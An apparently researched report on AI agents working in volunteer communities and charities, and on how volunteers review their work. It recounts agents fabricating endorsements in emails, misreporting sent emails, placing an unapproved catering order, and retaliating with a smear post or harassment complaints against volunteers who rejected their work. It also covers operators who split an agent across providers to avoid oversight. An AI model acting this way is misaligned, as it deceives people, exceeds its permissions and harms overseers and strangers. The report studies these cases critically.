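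It's unclear whether the Devoe Park cleanup took place as planned on Saturday, February 14, because AI Digest's summary of the goal ends the day before. A later AI Digest page lists a toolkit for organizing cleanups "based on real experience from AI Village's Devoe Park cleanup," which suggests that people turned up. But the description gives no date or attendance, and several times that week the agents had thought they had finished work when they hadn't.

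### Emails to strangers

In the fall of 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to nonprofits and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces how one false claim grew.

The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty, and Claude Opus 4.1 had built a website that checks which benefits a person might qualify for. When the agents wrote to nonprofits about it, only Heifer International, an anti-hunger charity, answered, and it sent two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Opus 4.1 then had both the rejection it had received and the supposed validation in its notes, and it later wrote in emails that Heifer was using the tool around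 the world. Kozobarich quotes a message with the claim that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

The agents then sent emails about their next project, a daily puzzle game. Most of the agents wrote accurately at first, but after five or ten emails they were falsely describing teachers who used the game in class and including testimonials. A misread reply can't explain these claims.

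Most of the three hundred emails were false, but that share is hard to treat as a failure rate because the emails weren't independent attempts. Once the claim about Heifer was in the agents' notes, it could turn up in every later message, so a few separate mistakes may account for many of the false emails. The agents also differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sent seven emails, and all of Gemini's were truthful, while GPT-5 made up endorsements.

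Even with everything logged, people could get the facts wrong. A machine-written summary on AI Digest says that the nonprofits sent no replies, although Heifer had replied twice. AI Village's post said that the team hadn't noticed any case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. Tekofsky reports that the team later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did.

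After the post about the 300 emails appeared on November 21, the project still let the agents email strangers. In December it asked them to do random acts of kindness, and on Christmas Day Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike responded furiously on Bluesky.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the Village's logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the end of the web address of a code change on GitHub, which displays the author's email. Over about six minutes and several sessions, it filled in the address, subject and message and pressed send. It then checked that its Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59 and recorded the act of kindness as complete. It had already written to the creators of two other programming languages.

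The agent should not have sent the email at all. It would still have scored well on most measures of reliability, including success rate, because it found the right person, sent what it meant to send and confirmed the result. A hospital or bank that judged an agent only by how many tasks it completed could overlook the same kind of error.

Willison criticized the project for letting the agents email strangers without human review, rather than for the agents' mistakes, which were bound to happen. Willison thought a human should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time but conceded that the team should probably have made the change when the agents began writing to organizations about poverty.

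Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy compared with taking away the agents' email accounts. But agents with a web browser could register for new accounts elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. By April 2026 the project had added the approval tool that the fundraising agents used. The order of events matters for the proving-ground argument because the project had a detailed public record of the problem for five weeks before a famous programmer's anger prompted it to act.

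Agents can affect strangers without contacting them, so requiring approval for contact doesn't cover every risk. In June 2026, according to AI Digest, agents with the goal of reducing global suffering put a website of safety advice online within eleven minutes. Within five days it had fourteen guides, including ones on extreme heat and on naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Newer models clearly produce more in less time, but the number of guides doesn't show whether the advice is right, and a wrong instruction about an overdose could kill someone.

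### A meetup and a pop-up village

Accounts of agents organizing events outside AI Village are less detailed. On April 1, 2026, a hotel in Manchester, England, hosted a free meetup for users of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), said that an agent named Gaskell had organized it "entirely," and listed five outside speakers and three sponsors. But according to Semafor, there were seven agents, and three people oversaw them.

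Gaskell had emailed Semafor's reporter to offer an exclusive story, and when the reporter asked, it admitted that it had offered the same exclusive to others. It refused to name them, saying its media list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell handed over the names and some of the correspondence. A charity that holds donors' details, or a clinic that holds patients', has reason to test whether an agent will disclose confidential information when someone asks for it indirectly.

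The logs also show that another agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval, a large sum for a student's free meetup, and then lost its access to email. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, said the agents didn't know the difference between public and private conversations.

A much larger trial took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Northern California where hundreds of people live together. The organizers offered participants personal agents that could recommend events, book places at them and negotiate introductions with other people's agents. According to the organizers' own report, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, participants sent 4,866 messages to 239 agents, or about 20 per agent. The agents identified 9,688 possible introductions and suggested 572 of them to people, who took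 up 147.

People therefore accepted about a quarter of the suggestions, but accepting one meant only starting a chat. The report also lists serious failures, including agents that made up personal details about their owners or credited them with ideas they had never had. One early tester praised the easy setup but a few messages later wondered where the agent had found its summary of the tester's life. The organizers counted messages and matches but gave no count of these errors, so the trial doesn't provide an error rate either.

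Participants also let AI personas, each meant to represent a resident, divide $10,000 among 35 community proposals. In each of ten rounds, the personas scored the proposals and explained their reasoning, and a program combined the scores to allocate $1,000. One resident said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. Nobody asked the residents to confirm the final allocation before the program recorded it. The organizers concluded that more consequential decisions would need this confirmation step, which their trial did not test.

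### What the nonprofit case studies measure

Nonprofits' case studies cover more ordinary work, but a charity has little reason to publish one if its pilot failed. None of the following systems had an outside observer like Kozobarich. It also matters whether each system is an agent at all, and whether anyone has measured what it does.

The Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ+ young people in crisis, is developing a system to fill in case records, summarize conversations and recommend wording for its counselors. According to Salesforce's *Supercharging Good*, the system is expected to cut administrative work after each contact by 55% and waiting times by 73%. Both figures are forecasts, published by the company that sells the software while the system was still in development. The benefits the article lists for ten other nonprofits' new agents are also forecasts or targets.

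Salesforce calls the Trevor Project's system an agent, but the description doesn't make clear whether it files records itself or only drafts them for a counselor to check and file. If it only drafts them, it's closer to an assistant than to an agent to which the counselor has delegated the task. The difference matters because another counselor may rely on the record to judge how much danger a young person is in. A forecast of time saved doesn't measure how often a summary might leave out a mention of self-harm.

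Givzey's fundraising avatar is more clearly an agent, because it decides what to send to donors, writes to them by text and email, and answers their replies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that it raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, with 0.1% of donors opting out. Both figures come from Givzey and, unlike Salesforce's forecasts, describe past results. The article mentions no comparison group, so readers can't tell how much the same donors would have given without the avatar.

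The choice of donors affected the results. Bucknell University assigned the avatar promising prospects and, according to Givzey's founder, raised over $250,000, about an eighth of the total for all 50 institutions. William & Mary began with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much, and its head of fundraising thinks better prospects would have brought better results. The low opt-out rate suggests the messages annoyed few people, but it doesn't show that the messages were accurate, since someone who receives a message with the wrong date may ignore it.

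These are universities with paid fundraisers, so their oversight may not resemble a small charity's. At the Illinois Institute of Technology, Susan Lewers supervises the avatar but doesn't approve its messages in advance. Instead, Lewers receives the same messages as the donors, sometimes tests the avatar with questions and reads its weekly report. The avatar once texted a year-end video to everyone on its list before Lewers had seen it. Lewers panicked briefly, but the video was fine. The avatar can use only approved material, which leaves it less room to make things up than the agents in AI Village had. Even so, an agent's report on its own week is weak evidence. In the Village, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported sending emails that it had never sent.

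Food Rescue US is the most relevant setting, because its volunteers collect surplus food from businesses and many of its site coordinators are volunteers too. Its AI system estimates the risk that a volunteer will cancel within 24 hours of a pickup and alerts the coordinator, who decides whether to send the volunteer a reminder, so the system isn't an agent. In Community IT Innovators' *Nonprofit AI Case Study in Food Rescue with Joe Robbins*, the charity's chief product officer says the first version had a "hit rate" of about 12% and later updates raised it to about 15%.

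Robbins doesn't define the term. If 15% is the share of flagged pickups that volunteers would have canceled late, the system is only somewhat better than chance, because 7% to 12% of all pickups need a last-minute substitute. If 15% is the share of late cancellations the system catches, it misses 85% of them. Robbins also says the system has caught thousands of pickups that would otherwise have become last-minute cancellations. But when a volunteer cancels early after a reminder, nobody can know whether that person would have canceled late without one. The charity could estimate the reminders' overall effect by withholding them from a random share of the flagged pickups and comparing the results.

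## How have agents harmed people in volunteer communities, and were the stakes low?

In early 2026, one agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and another drew Wikipedia editors into a dispute about their own conduct. The known damage is a hostile web page and many hours of volunteers' time, which fits the premise that mistakes in volunteer settings do little harm. But that is true only of some tasks. Some volunteers maintain software that thousands of other programs need, and some charities advise people in crisis. An agent given a modest task may also be able to hurt people in ways unrelated to that task.

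### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, sent the project a pull request meant to speed up some of its code. Shambaugh closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes this as routine, because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code.

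The agent had also picked an easy task meant for human newcomers. According to Willison (2026), the maintainers had labeled it "Good first issue." Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the problem than it would have taken to fix it, so that a beginner could learn from a "low-stakes scenario."

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words entitled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story." It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information. In the post, it included invented details and blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice. The agent then linked to the post in the pull request's discussion. It later apologized, but the post stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

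The harm came from what the agent did outside the coding task, using a blog that its operator had told it to set up, and not from its code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change no matter who submitted it. A dataset like AIDev would record the whole episode as one rejected pull request.

The harm people actually suffered is harder to measure. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He believes the damage was limited partly because he was unusually well prepared. He knew that an AI had written the post, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and was free to spend hours that same day drafting a reply. A maintainer who thought the post came from an obsessive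 stranger could have suffered much more.

### What the operator did, and didn't do

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer with no access to the operator's own files) and gave it separate accounts. The agent also switched between AI models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. These precautions protected the operator's data and privacy, but not the people the agent dealt with.

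The agent set its own reminders to look for projects, write fixes and answer comments. The operator had asked it to blog about its work, which meant not having to read messages from it. When the agent reported that someone had mentioned it or commented on a pull request, the operator had a chance to step in, but usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me." By the operator's account, nobody read the attack before the agent published it, and when criticism followed, the operator told the agent only "you should act more professional."

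A plain-English instruction file set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, push back when people tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. The only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh stresses how tame the file is, with none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. But it also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared or changed.

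The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator never explained why. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator's apology applied only "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

### Did the agent act alone?

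Shambaugh considers three explanations and puts odds on each.

**The agent acted without instruction or approval (75%).** GitHub records show that it was active at regular intervals for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. It researched and wrote posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could, in a style typical of AI. The operator's statement reads differently, with spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologized and attacked nobody else, which doesn't suggest a person trying to cause trouble. Within this 75%, Shambaugh leaves open whether the operator wrote the combative instructions or the agent arrived at them by editing its own file.

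**The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).** The operator is anonymous, so nobody can verify the statement or the instruction file. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and had a motive if they wanted attention. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks that was probably an unconnected opportunist.

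**A person wrote the post, or had a chatbot write it, and posed as an agent (5%).** No agent was known to have done anything like this before. Researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people pretending to be bots.

The 59-hour stretch is good evidence against a lone person at a keyboard. It is much less useful for choosing between the first two explanations, because an agent that runs day and night leaves the same trace whether or not its operator once typed "hit back." The writing speed and style have the same limitation. The main evidence for the first explanation over the second is the operator's own word, the apology and the lack of further attacks. The 75% estimate is therefore a reasonable personal judgment, and the operator's message logs could change it a great deal.

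Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters to the public whether an operator ordered the attack, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. It matters more for judging whether agents can be trusted with high-stakes work. A hospital chooses the staff who would operate its agents, so it would learn little about those agents from a smear that someone else's operator ordered. But if an agent attacked the person who refused its work without being told to, any employer would have a reason to restrict what its agents can publish. The agent in this case probably did act on its own, but that isn't certain.

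### An uninvited editor on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and creating new ones, including one on Long Bets. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls that article a competent summary that could pass a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and on March 6 they flagged the writing as AI-generated.

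The agent soon disclosed that it was built with Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, and it put a notice on its user page. One editor halted it, and another blocked the account because it lacked the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Within a week, the editor who had blocked it asked what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and gave its alleged operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities, so the editors now had a privacy problem as well.

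A second attempt to halt the agent failed. The agent responded with a long complaint that accused an editor of incivility and harassment, argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private person, and urged uninvolved editors to take the case further. Administrators then stopped it from posting even on its own discussion page.

After it was blocked, the agent published a blog post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), in which it accepted that the block was fair but objected to the questions that followed. According to the post, the operator had set a general direction, the agent had chosen the articles, and nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live. The post did not mention the conduct complaint.

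The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the chief technology officer of a financial company. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, says Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked important topics and considered the ban an overreaction. Jacobs also "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog post is weak evidence of what an agent does when left alone. The post is also an unreliable record, because in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the agent claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but by The Wikipedian's dates it had been editing for less than a week.

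The direct damage was slight. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, and editors replaced the Long Bets article with a redirect. The Wikipedian concludes that the agent caused far more drama than damage to the encyclopedia. But the editors cannot get back the time they spent, and neither account records how much time that was or how many of the agent's factual claims were correct.

Both this agent and MJ Rathbun had harmless-sounding tasks, and both turned against the volunteers who stopped them. An operator who judges the stakes only by the task, such as adding an article or speeding up some code, would miss the most harmful part of each episode.

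### When other software depends on the project

Sources disagree about how widely matplotlib is used. Shambaugh gives about 130 million downloads a month. ecosyste.ms' *matplotlib*, a page of package statistics from early 2026, lists 142 million in a month. pepy.tech's *matplotlib* lists 205 million in 30 days around the middle of the year, including downloads by automated systems. *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* (2026) gives 1.3 billion a month, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. That figure can't be right, because at that rate matplotlib would have passed its all-time total of 4.3 billion downloads in under four months.

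Even the correct download figures don't show how many people use matplotlib, because a company's testing system may download the same library hundreds of times a day. A better guide to its reach is the number of other packages that need it to work, which ecosyste.ms puts at 16,574. Matplotlib's users include professionals whose work affects other people's money. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that many actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, use it in their paid jobs.

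An honest mistake in a charting library will usually produce an ugly or broken chart. Malicious code can do more harm, because a Python package can generally do whatever the person running it can, including reading their files. Maintainers can withdraw a bad release, but they can't undo what it has already done on other people's computers.

A pull request is low-stakes only because a maintainer can refuse it. MJ Rathbun's attack put pressure on the maintainer. Shambaugh describes it as an influence operation against a gatekeeper of the software supply chain, the packages that other programs are built from. There is no evidence that the agent's code was malicious, and the pressure failed.

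Such pressure has worked before, without AI agents. XZ Utils is a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and for years it had one overstretched volunteer maintainer. In 2022, several accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer to bring in help. A contributor named Jia Tan gradually gained control of releases, and in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into computers that used the tool. Before it reached most systems, a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund found it by chance while investigating why some logins were half a second slow. An agent can write complaints like those day and night for almost no money.

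### When the charity serves people in crisis

The clearest example of a charity misjudging the stakes involves a chatbot called Tessa, which was not an agent because it talked to people about body image and eating disorders but took no actions on their behalf. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed the helpline that its paid staff and volunteers had run for more than 20 years and planned to offer Tessa instead. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that NEDA made the decision after the helpline's employees voted to unionize.

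Tessa then recommended that people count calories and aim to eat up to 1,000 calories a day less than they burned. Following that advice can worsen anorexia, which can be fatal. Sharon Maxwell wrote on Instagram that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her own eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot offline within days. Its chief executive said the advice went against the charity's policies and core beliefs, according to The Washington Times (2023). It is not known how many people received such advice or whether any of them followed it.

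Earlier randomized trials had found Tessa effective under controlled conditions, as *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp and Hu, 2026) notes. But Michigan Public (2023) reports that the weight-loss advice came from AI capabilities added after researchers had designed the chatbot, and *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* also attributes the advice to a new generative AI feature.

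Researchers had described Tessa as rule-based, meaning that it chose from replies people had written in advance, but *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that it also included a proprietary AI algorithm. When one user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognizing their great qualities.

The trials were evidence about the version people tested, but the public got a different one. An agent's record can become outdated in the same way whenever its operator switches to a new model, rewrites its instructions or gives it another tool. MJ Rathbun's operator routinely switched models, so even a long period of good behavior would have been hard to credit to any one system.

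NEDA switched Tessa off easily, but that didn't bring back the helpline. In October 2026, the help menu on NEDA's website listed a screening tool, a treatment search and advice on supporting someone else, but no helpline or chatbot. If a charity dismisses its staff when it adopts an AI system, the mistake is harder to reverse, even if the charity can remove the software quickly.

Results from later chatbots are mixed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a trial in which symptoms fell more among people who used a generative chatbot than among people on a waiting list. That doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with a trained person on a helpline. Sharp and Hu surveyed 230 users of JEM, a rule-based chatbot in Australia and Canada, and found high satisfaction, but the respondents volunteered, so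 the survey may have missed people who left after a bad experience. Many people also take the same questions to ordinary chatbots, and *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reports that the answers could be making some users' eating disorders worse.

### Experiments on people who didn't agree

MJ Rathbun's operator called the project an experiment, but neither Shambaugh nor the other maintainers had agreed to take part. Wikipedia's editors hadn't agreed to test TomWikiAssist, and Rob Pike hadn't asked for AI Village's thank-you note. Two university studies had already caused anger because researchers experimented on online communities without permission. Those researchers defended their work more carefully than the agents' operators have.

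In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. They used false names to send its maintainers "hypocrite commits," small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced worse ones. Linux is only partly a volunteer setting because many of its developers are paid, but they were not paid to take part in this research.

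The researchers argued that the study would make open-source software safer. They said they had designed it to keep flaws out of Linux. As soon as anyone approved a patch, they would tell the maintainers about the problem and supply a correct patch. The university's ethics board judged that the work was not research on human subjects. The researchers also said they couldn't ask permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. This is a serious argument, since a test of whether reviewers notice an attack shows little if they expect one.

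The maintainers were furious when they found out. In April 2021, after another Minnesota researcher sent poor-quality patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. The researchers said those patches had nothing to do with the earlier study, but the maintainers no longer trusted them. Linux developers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were fine but 39 needed fixing. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that reviewers had caught or ignored all the deliberately faulty patches, so the greatest harm was probably the effort spent rechecking honest work. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

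Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Unpaid moderators run the forum, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another AI model to infer the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

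The moderators learned of the study only after the posting had ended. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologized, but argued that the risk of AI manipulating opinion was important enough to justify the study. They said disclosure would have ruined the study, and that one of them had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful. The university's ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

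Reading every comment may have prevented some harm, but it didn't address the main complaint. People had described their beliefs, and sometimes painful experiences, to accounts they thought belonged to people with similar experiences. This wronged them even if no single comment was dangerous.

Both teams had at least some plan for limiting harm, and both worked for institutions that could investigate complaints. But MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, read nothing in advance and left the agent running after it had attacked someone. The operator also had no need for secrecy, because an experiment to see whether an agent can write useful scientific software doesn't depend on surprise. The operator could have asked projects whether they wanted to take part, and Matplotlib had in effect already answered. Larson (2026), a Python developer who has written about AI-generated security reports, points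 out that the project had published a clear policy on AI contributions and that the agent's attack came after the project enforced it.

Consent is therefore possible for much of this testing, though relying on it weakens the evidence somewhat. Projects that agree to host an agent are likely to have more time, interest or money than those that refuse, so their experience may be unusually good. A project also can't consent for everyone an agent might affect. Matplotlib's maintainers could agree to do the extra reviewing, but they couldn't accept the risk for users of the thousands of packages that depend on their code. A crisis charity is even less able to accept risks for others, because someone who badly needs help may agree to talk to any person or agent that answers.

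## How do volunteers check agents' work, and can they keep up?

Volunteers can check automated work well when they know who runs it, approve one narrow task at a time and can undo its mistakes. Wikipedia designed its bot approval process for these conditions. Volunteers struggle when strangers' agents send them work that a person has to read, which increasingly happens to open-source maintainers. In 2026, several projects responded by giving outsiders fewer ways or reasons to submit work.

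### How Wikipedia approves a bot

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits without a person deciding on each change. A typical bot isn't an agent, because it repeats one fixed job and plans nothing. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, bots need approval because they can edit much faster than people, get less scrutiny per edit and can cause severe disruption when they malfunction. Approval takes several steps:

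1. The operator applies in public, stating exactly what the bot will do and how fast it will run, with links to discussions in which other editors agreed that they want the work done. The operator must be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of task. The bot gets its own account, which names the operator.
2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, and the bot runs slowly enough for other people to check them too.
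3. Editors and members of the group comment on the results. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial.
4. The group approves or declines that one task. If it has approved a bot to remove deleted categories from articles, the operator needs further approval before the bot can remove deleted files.
5. The bot starts work, and its edits stay in each page's public history. Anyone can undo them. If the bot malfunctions, editors can use its stop button, if it has one, or ask an administrator to block the account. The group can also withdraw its approval.

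A trial catches mistakes that are common enough to appear in a small sample. A bot that gets one edit in 20 wrong has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 edits, but a bot that gets one in 1,000 wrong has only a 5% chance. When the trial misses a mistake, volunteers can find it in the bot's public edit history and block the bot. The operator must also repair any damage, so people must be able to find the operator, a requirement that MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator would not have met.

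The policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee every case in which the bot would be wrong. When an agent writes or rewrites articles, almost all of its changes depend on context.

### ClueBot NG's error rate

A bot that reverts vandalism is an exception to the rule about context, provided the community has accepted its error rate. ClueBot NG, which began trials in 2010, uses machine learning to score each new edit and reverts those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more vandalism but also produces more false positives, which are good edits reverted by mistake.

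The bot's own Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, gives results from tests on edits that the developers kept out of its training data. When they capped false positives at 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the cap to 0.1%, and it caught about 40%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 edits include 500 acts of vandalism. At the old setting, the bot reverts about 24 good edits and catches 275 acts of vandalism. At the new setting, it reverts about ten good edits and catches 200 acts of vandalism. The change therefore spares about 14 good edits but leaves volunteers with 75 more acts of vandalism to find.

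Participants debated this trade-off in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a public discussion held during the bot's trial. One editor posted good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. Someone replied that some false positives were inevitable and that people had generally accepted a rate of 0.25%. Another participant thought it was discouraging for a user to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal.

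ClueBot NG has a measured failure rate for a stated task, which almost no agents in charities and community groups have. The rate applies only to that task at that setting, and the community accepted it knowing that anyone could restore a good edit the bot had removed.

Outages showed how much volunteers relied on ClueBot NG. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker studied four periods in early 2011 when the bot was down for days or weeks. People and other tools eventually reverted the bad edits, but took almost twice as long. For an encyclopedia, that delay means more readers see a vandalized page. In work where harm is immediate, a slow backup may come too late to prevent it.

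### Agents that don't apply

The approval process screens only operators who apply. TomWikiAssist edited without approval until volunteers noticed its writing style. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had tried to edit its wikis without disclosure or approval. None of the edits to Wikipedia pages that the foundation found had gone live (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Some edits were potentially malicious attempts to fetch data from other websites by misusing a citation tool.

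Speed used to help editors spot unapproved bots. By convention, a bot needs explicit permission to make more than 20 edits a minute, and editors can reasonably suspect an account that edits nearly that fast. But an agent that spends ten minutes on an article and then moves to another looks like a keen newcomer. Volunteers then have to judge it by the content of its edits, which takes much longer than checking their timestamps.

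The process also works only if the operator can describe the task in advance. A trial can cover a task like "remove deleted categories", but "improve Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety" could involve almost any kind of edit, so 50 good edits would be weak evidence that the next 50 will be good. Operators can also make small changes to an approved bot without applying again. That is sensible for a fixed program, but an operator might consider switching to a new AI model a small change, even though it alters how the agent does everything.

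Part of the policy would still work on an agent that nobody can identify. Large-scale or high-speed editing must stop if it causes errors that an attentive person wouldn't make, whether a person or a program is responsible. Volunteers can enforce that rule without proving who or what is behind an account, but they have to find the errors first.

### Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors went further and restricted the text itself. Their earlier guideline, adopted on November 24, 2025 and quoted by Willison (2025), covered only new articles generated from scratch. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use these models to generate or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions:

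- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Wording that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a few days later narrows this to "basic copyedits."
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. According to Quartz, they must know the source language well enough to check the result.

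Quartz reports that English Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content passed on March 20 by 40 votes to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the ban was partly a response to limited review capacity, as administrators were getting more and more reports about AI-written text and editors were "being overwhelmed." The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

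A ban saves time only if volunteers can recognize what it covers. Under the guideline, style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's main content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. Somebody may still have to open the cited sources and check whether they support the article, which is the slow work that had overwhelmed editors before the ban. Once editors have established that a model wrote the text, the ban lets them remove it without arguing over each sentence.

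### The maintainer's right to refuse

Wikipedia edits usually go live before volunteers check and correct them. In open-source projects the check comes first, because a pull request doesn't affect the software's users until someone merges it. Checking changes before they take effect is better suited to high-stakes work.

A project's automated tests catch code that fails in ways somebody anticipated. By reading the code, a maintainer can also catch changes that work but duplicate other code, don't fit the project or will be hard to maintain. A subtle flaw that the tests don't cover will get through if the maintainer misses it, which can happen when they are tired.

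A maintainer's right to refuse strangers' contributions protects a project only if the people who can merge are trustworthy and read what they merge. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), Chiang points out that the malicious releases in the XZ Utils attack and the later Shai-Hulud worm came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. Many of the agents' pull requests in AIDev also came from project insiders, who can often merge their own work.

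The work of contributing also used to filter out most people who weren't serious, without any effort from maintainers. In a post that Chiang cites, a maintainer of Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices around the home, says a contributor had to understand the code, write the change, run the tests and explain the result. An agent can now produce the code and the explanation in minutes, but the maintainer still has to check both.

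Agents can overburden maintainers even if each one sends few pull requests. If 30 people each set an agent to send one polite, plausible pull request a month, no single account's activity is unusual, but the maintainers have another request to read almost every day.

### The arithmetic of review

The weekly time spent checking is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick estimated that reading and understanding one security report takes 30 minutes to an hour, before starting on a fix, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

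Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week and receives ten reports a week (both figures are invented). At 45 minutes each, the reports take seven and a half hours, so the volunteer falls behind by about three a week and has more than 170 unread after a year. To keep up, the volunteer would have to spend only 30 minutes on each report, the bottom of the ImageMagick range. If the number of reports doubled, each would get 15 minutes.

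When volunteers are short of time, unreviewed work can pile up, or they can check it less carefully. A backlog is easy to see, but the project's records don't show whether a reviewer spent an hour on a change before merging it or only glanced at it. A project that seems to be keeping up may therefore have stopped checking properly.

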